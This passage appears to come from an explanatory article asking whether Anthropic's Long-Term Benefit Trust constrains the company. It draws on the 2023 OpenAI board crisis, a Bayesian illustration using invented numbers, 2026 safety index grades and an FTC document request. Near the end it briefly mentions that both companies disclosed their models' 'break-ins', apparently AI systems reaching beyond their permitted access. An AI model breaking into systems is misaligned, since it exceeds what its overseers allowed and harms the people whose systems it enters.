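After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. Time reported that he told them it couldn't. Amodei said that Anthropic's checks and balances made such an episode much less likely. They have been right so far, as Anthropic's board has had no public clash with its managers and no trustee has publicly opposed a release.

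Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the Trust tested. The disputes at OpenAI have been bitter, but they produced sworn testimony, a technical report and a state lawsuit. A quiet record at Anthropic could mean that the trustees persuaded managers in private, that managers dropped risky plans because they expected the trustees to object, or that the trustees did nothing.

The lack of a public clash is only weak evidence that the Trust has no influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks the Trust is equally likely to restrain Anthropic or to have no effect, and that the chance of a public clash by now was 10 percent if it does restrain Anthropic and 2 percent if it doesn't. After three years with no clash, the outsider should put the chance that the Trust restrains Anthropic at 48 percent, down from 50. The Trust has also had few chances to use its full power, since its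 majority on the board was so brief.

The Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic only slightly above OpenAI in its summer 2026 index, which scores policies and governance among other things. According to Gonzales, Anthropic got a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, and both got a D+ for existential safety. The index used evidence only up to 3 June, before either company disclosed its models' break-ins.

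Better evidence about the Trust may first come from someone other than Anthropic. If any of the documents that the Federal Trade Commission demanded in October become public, they could show whether the trustees knew about the break-ins or the dropped commitment before everyone else, and what they said about them.
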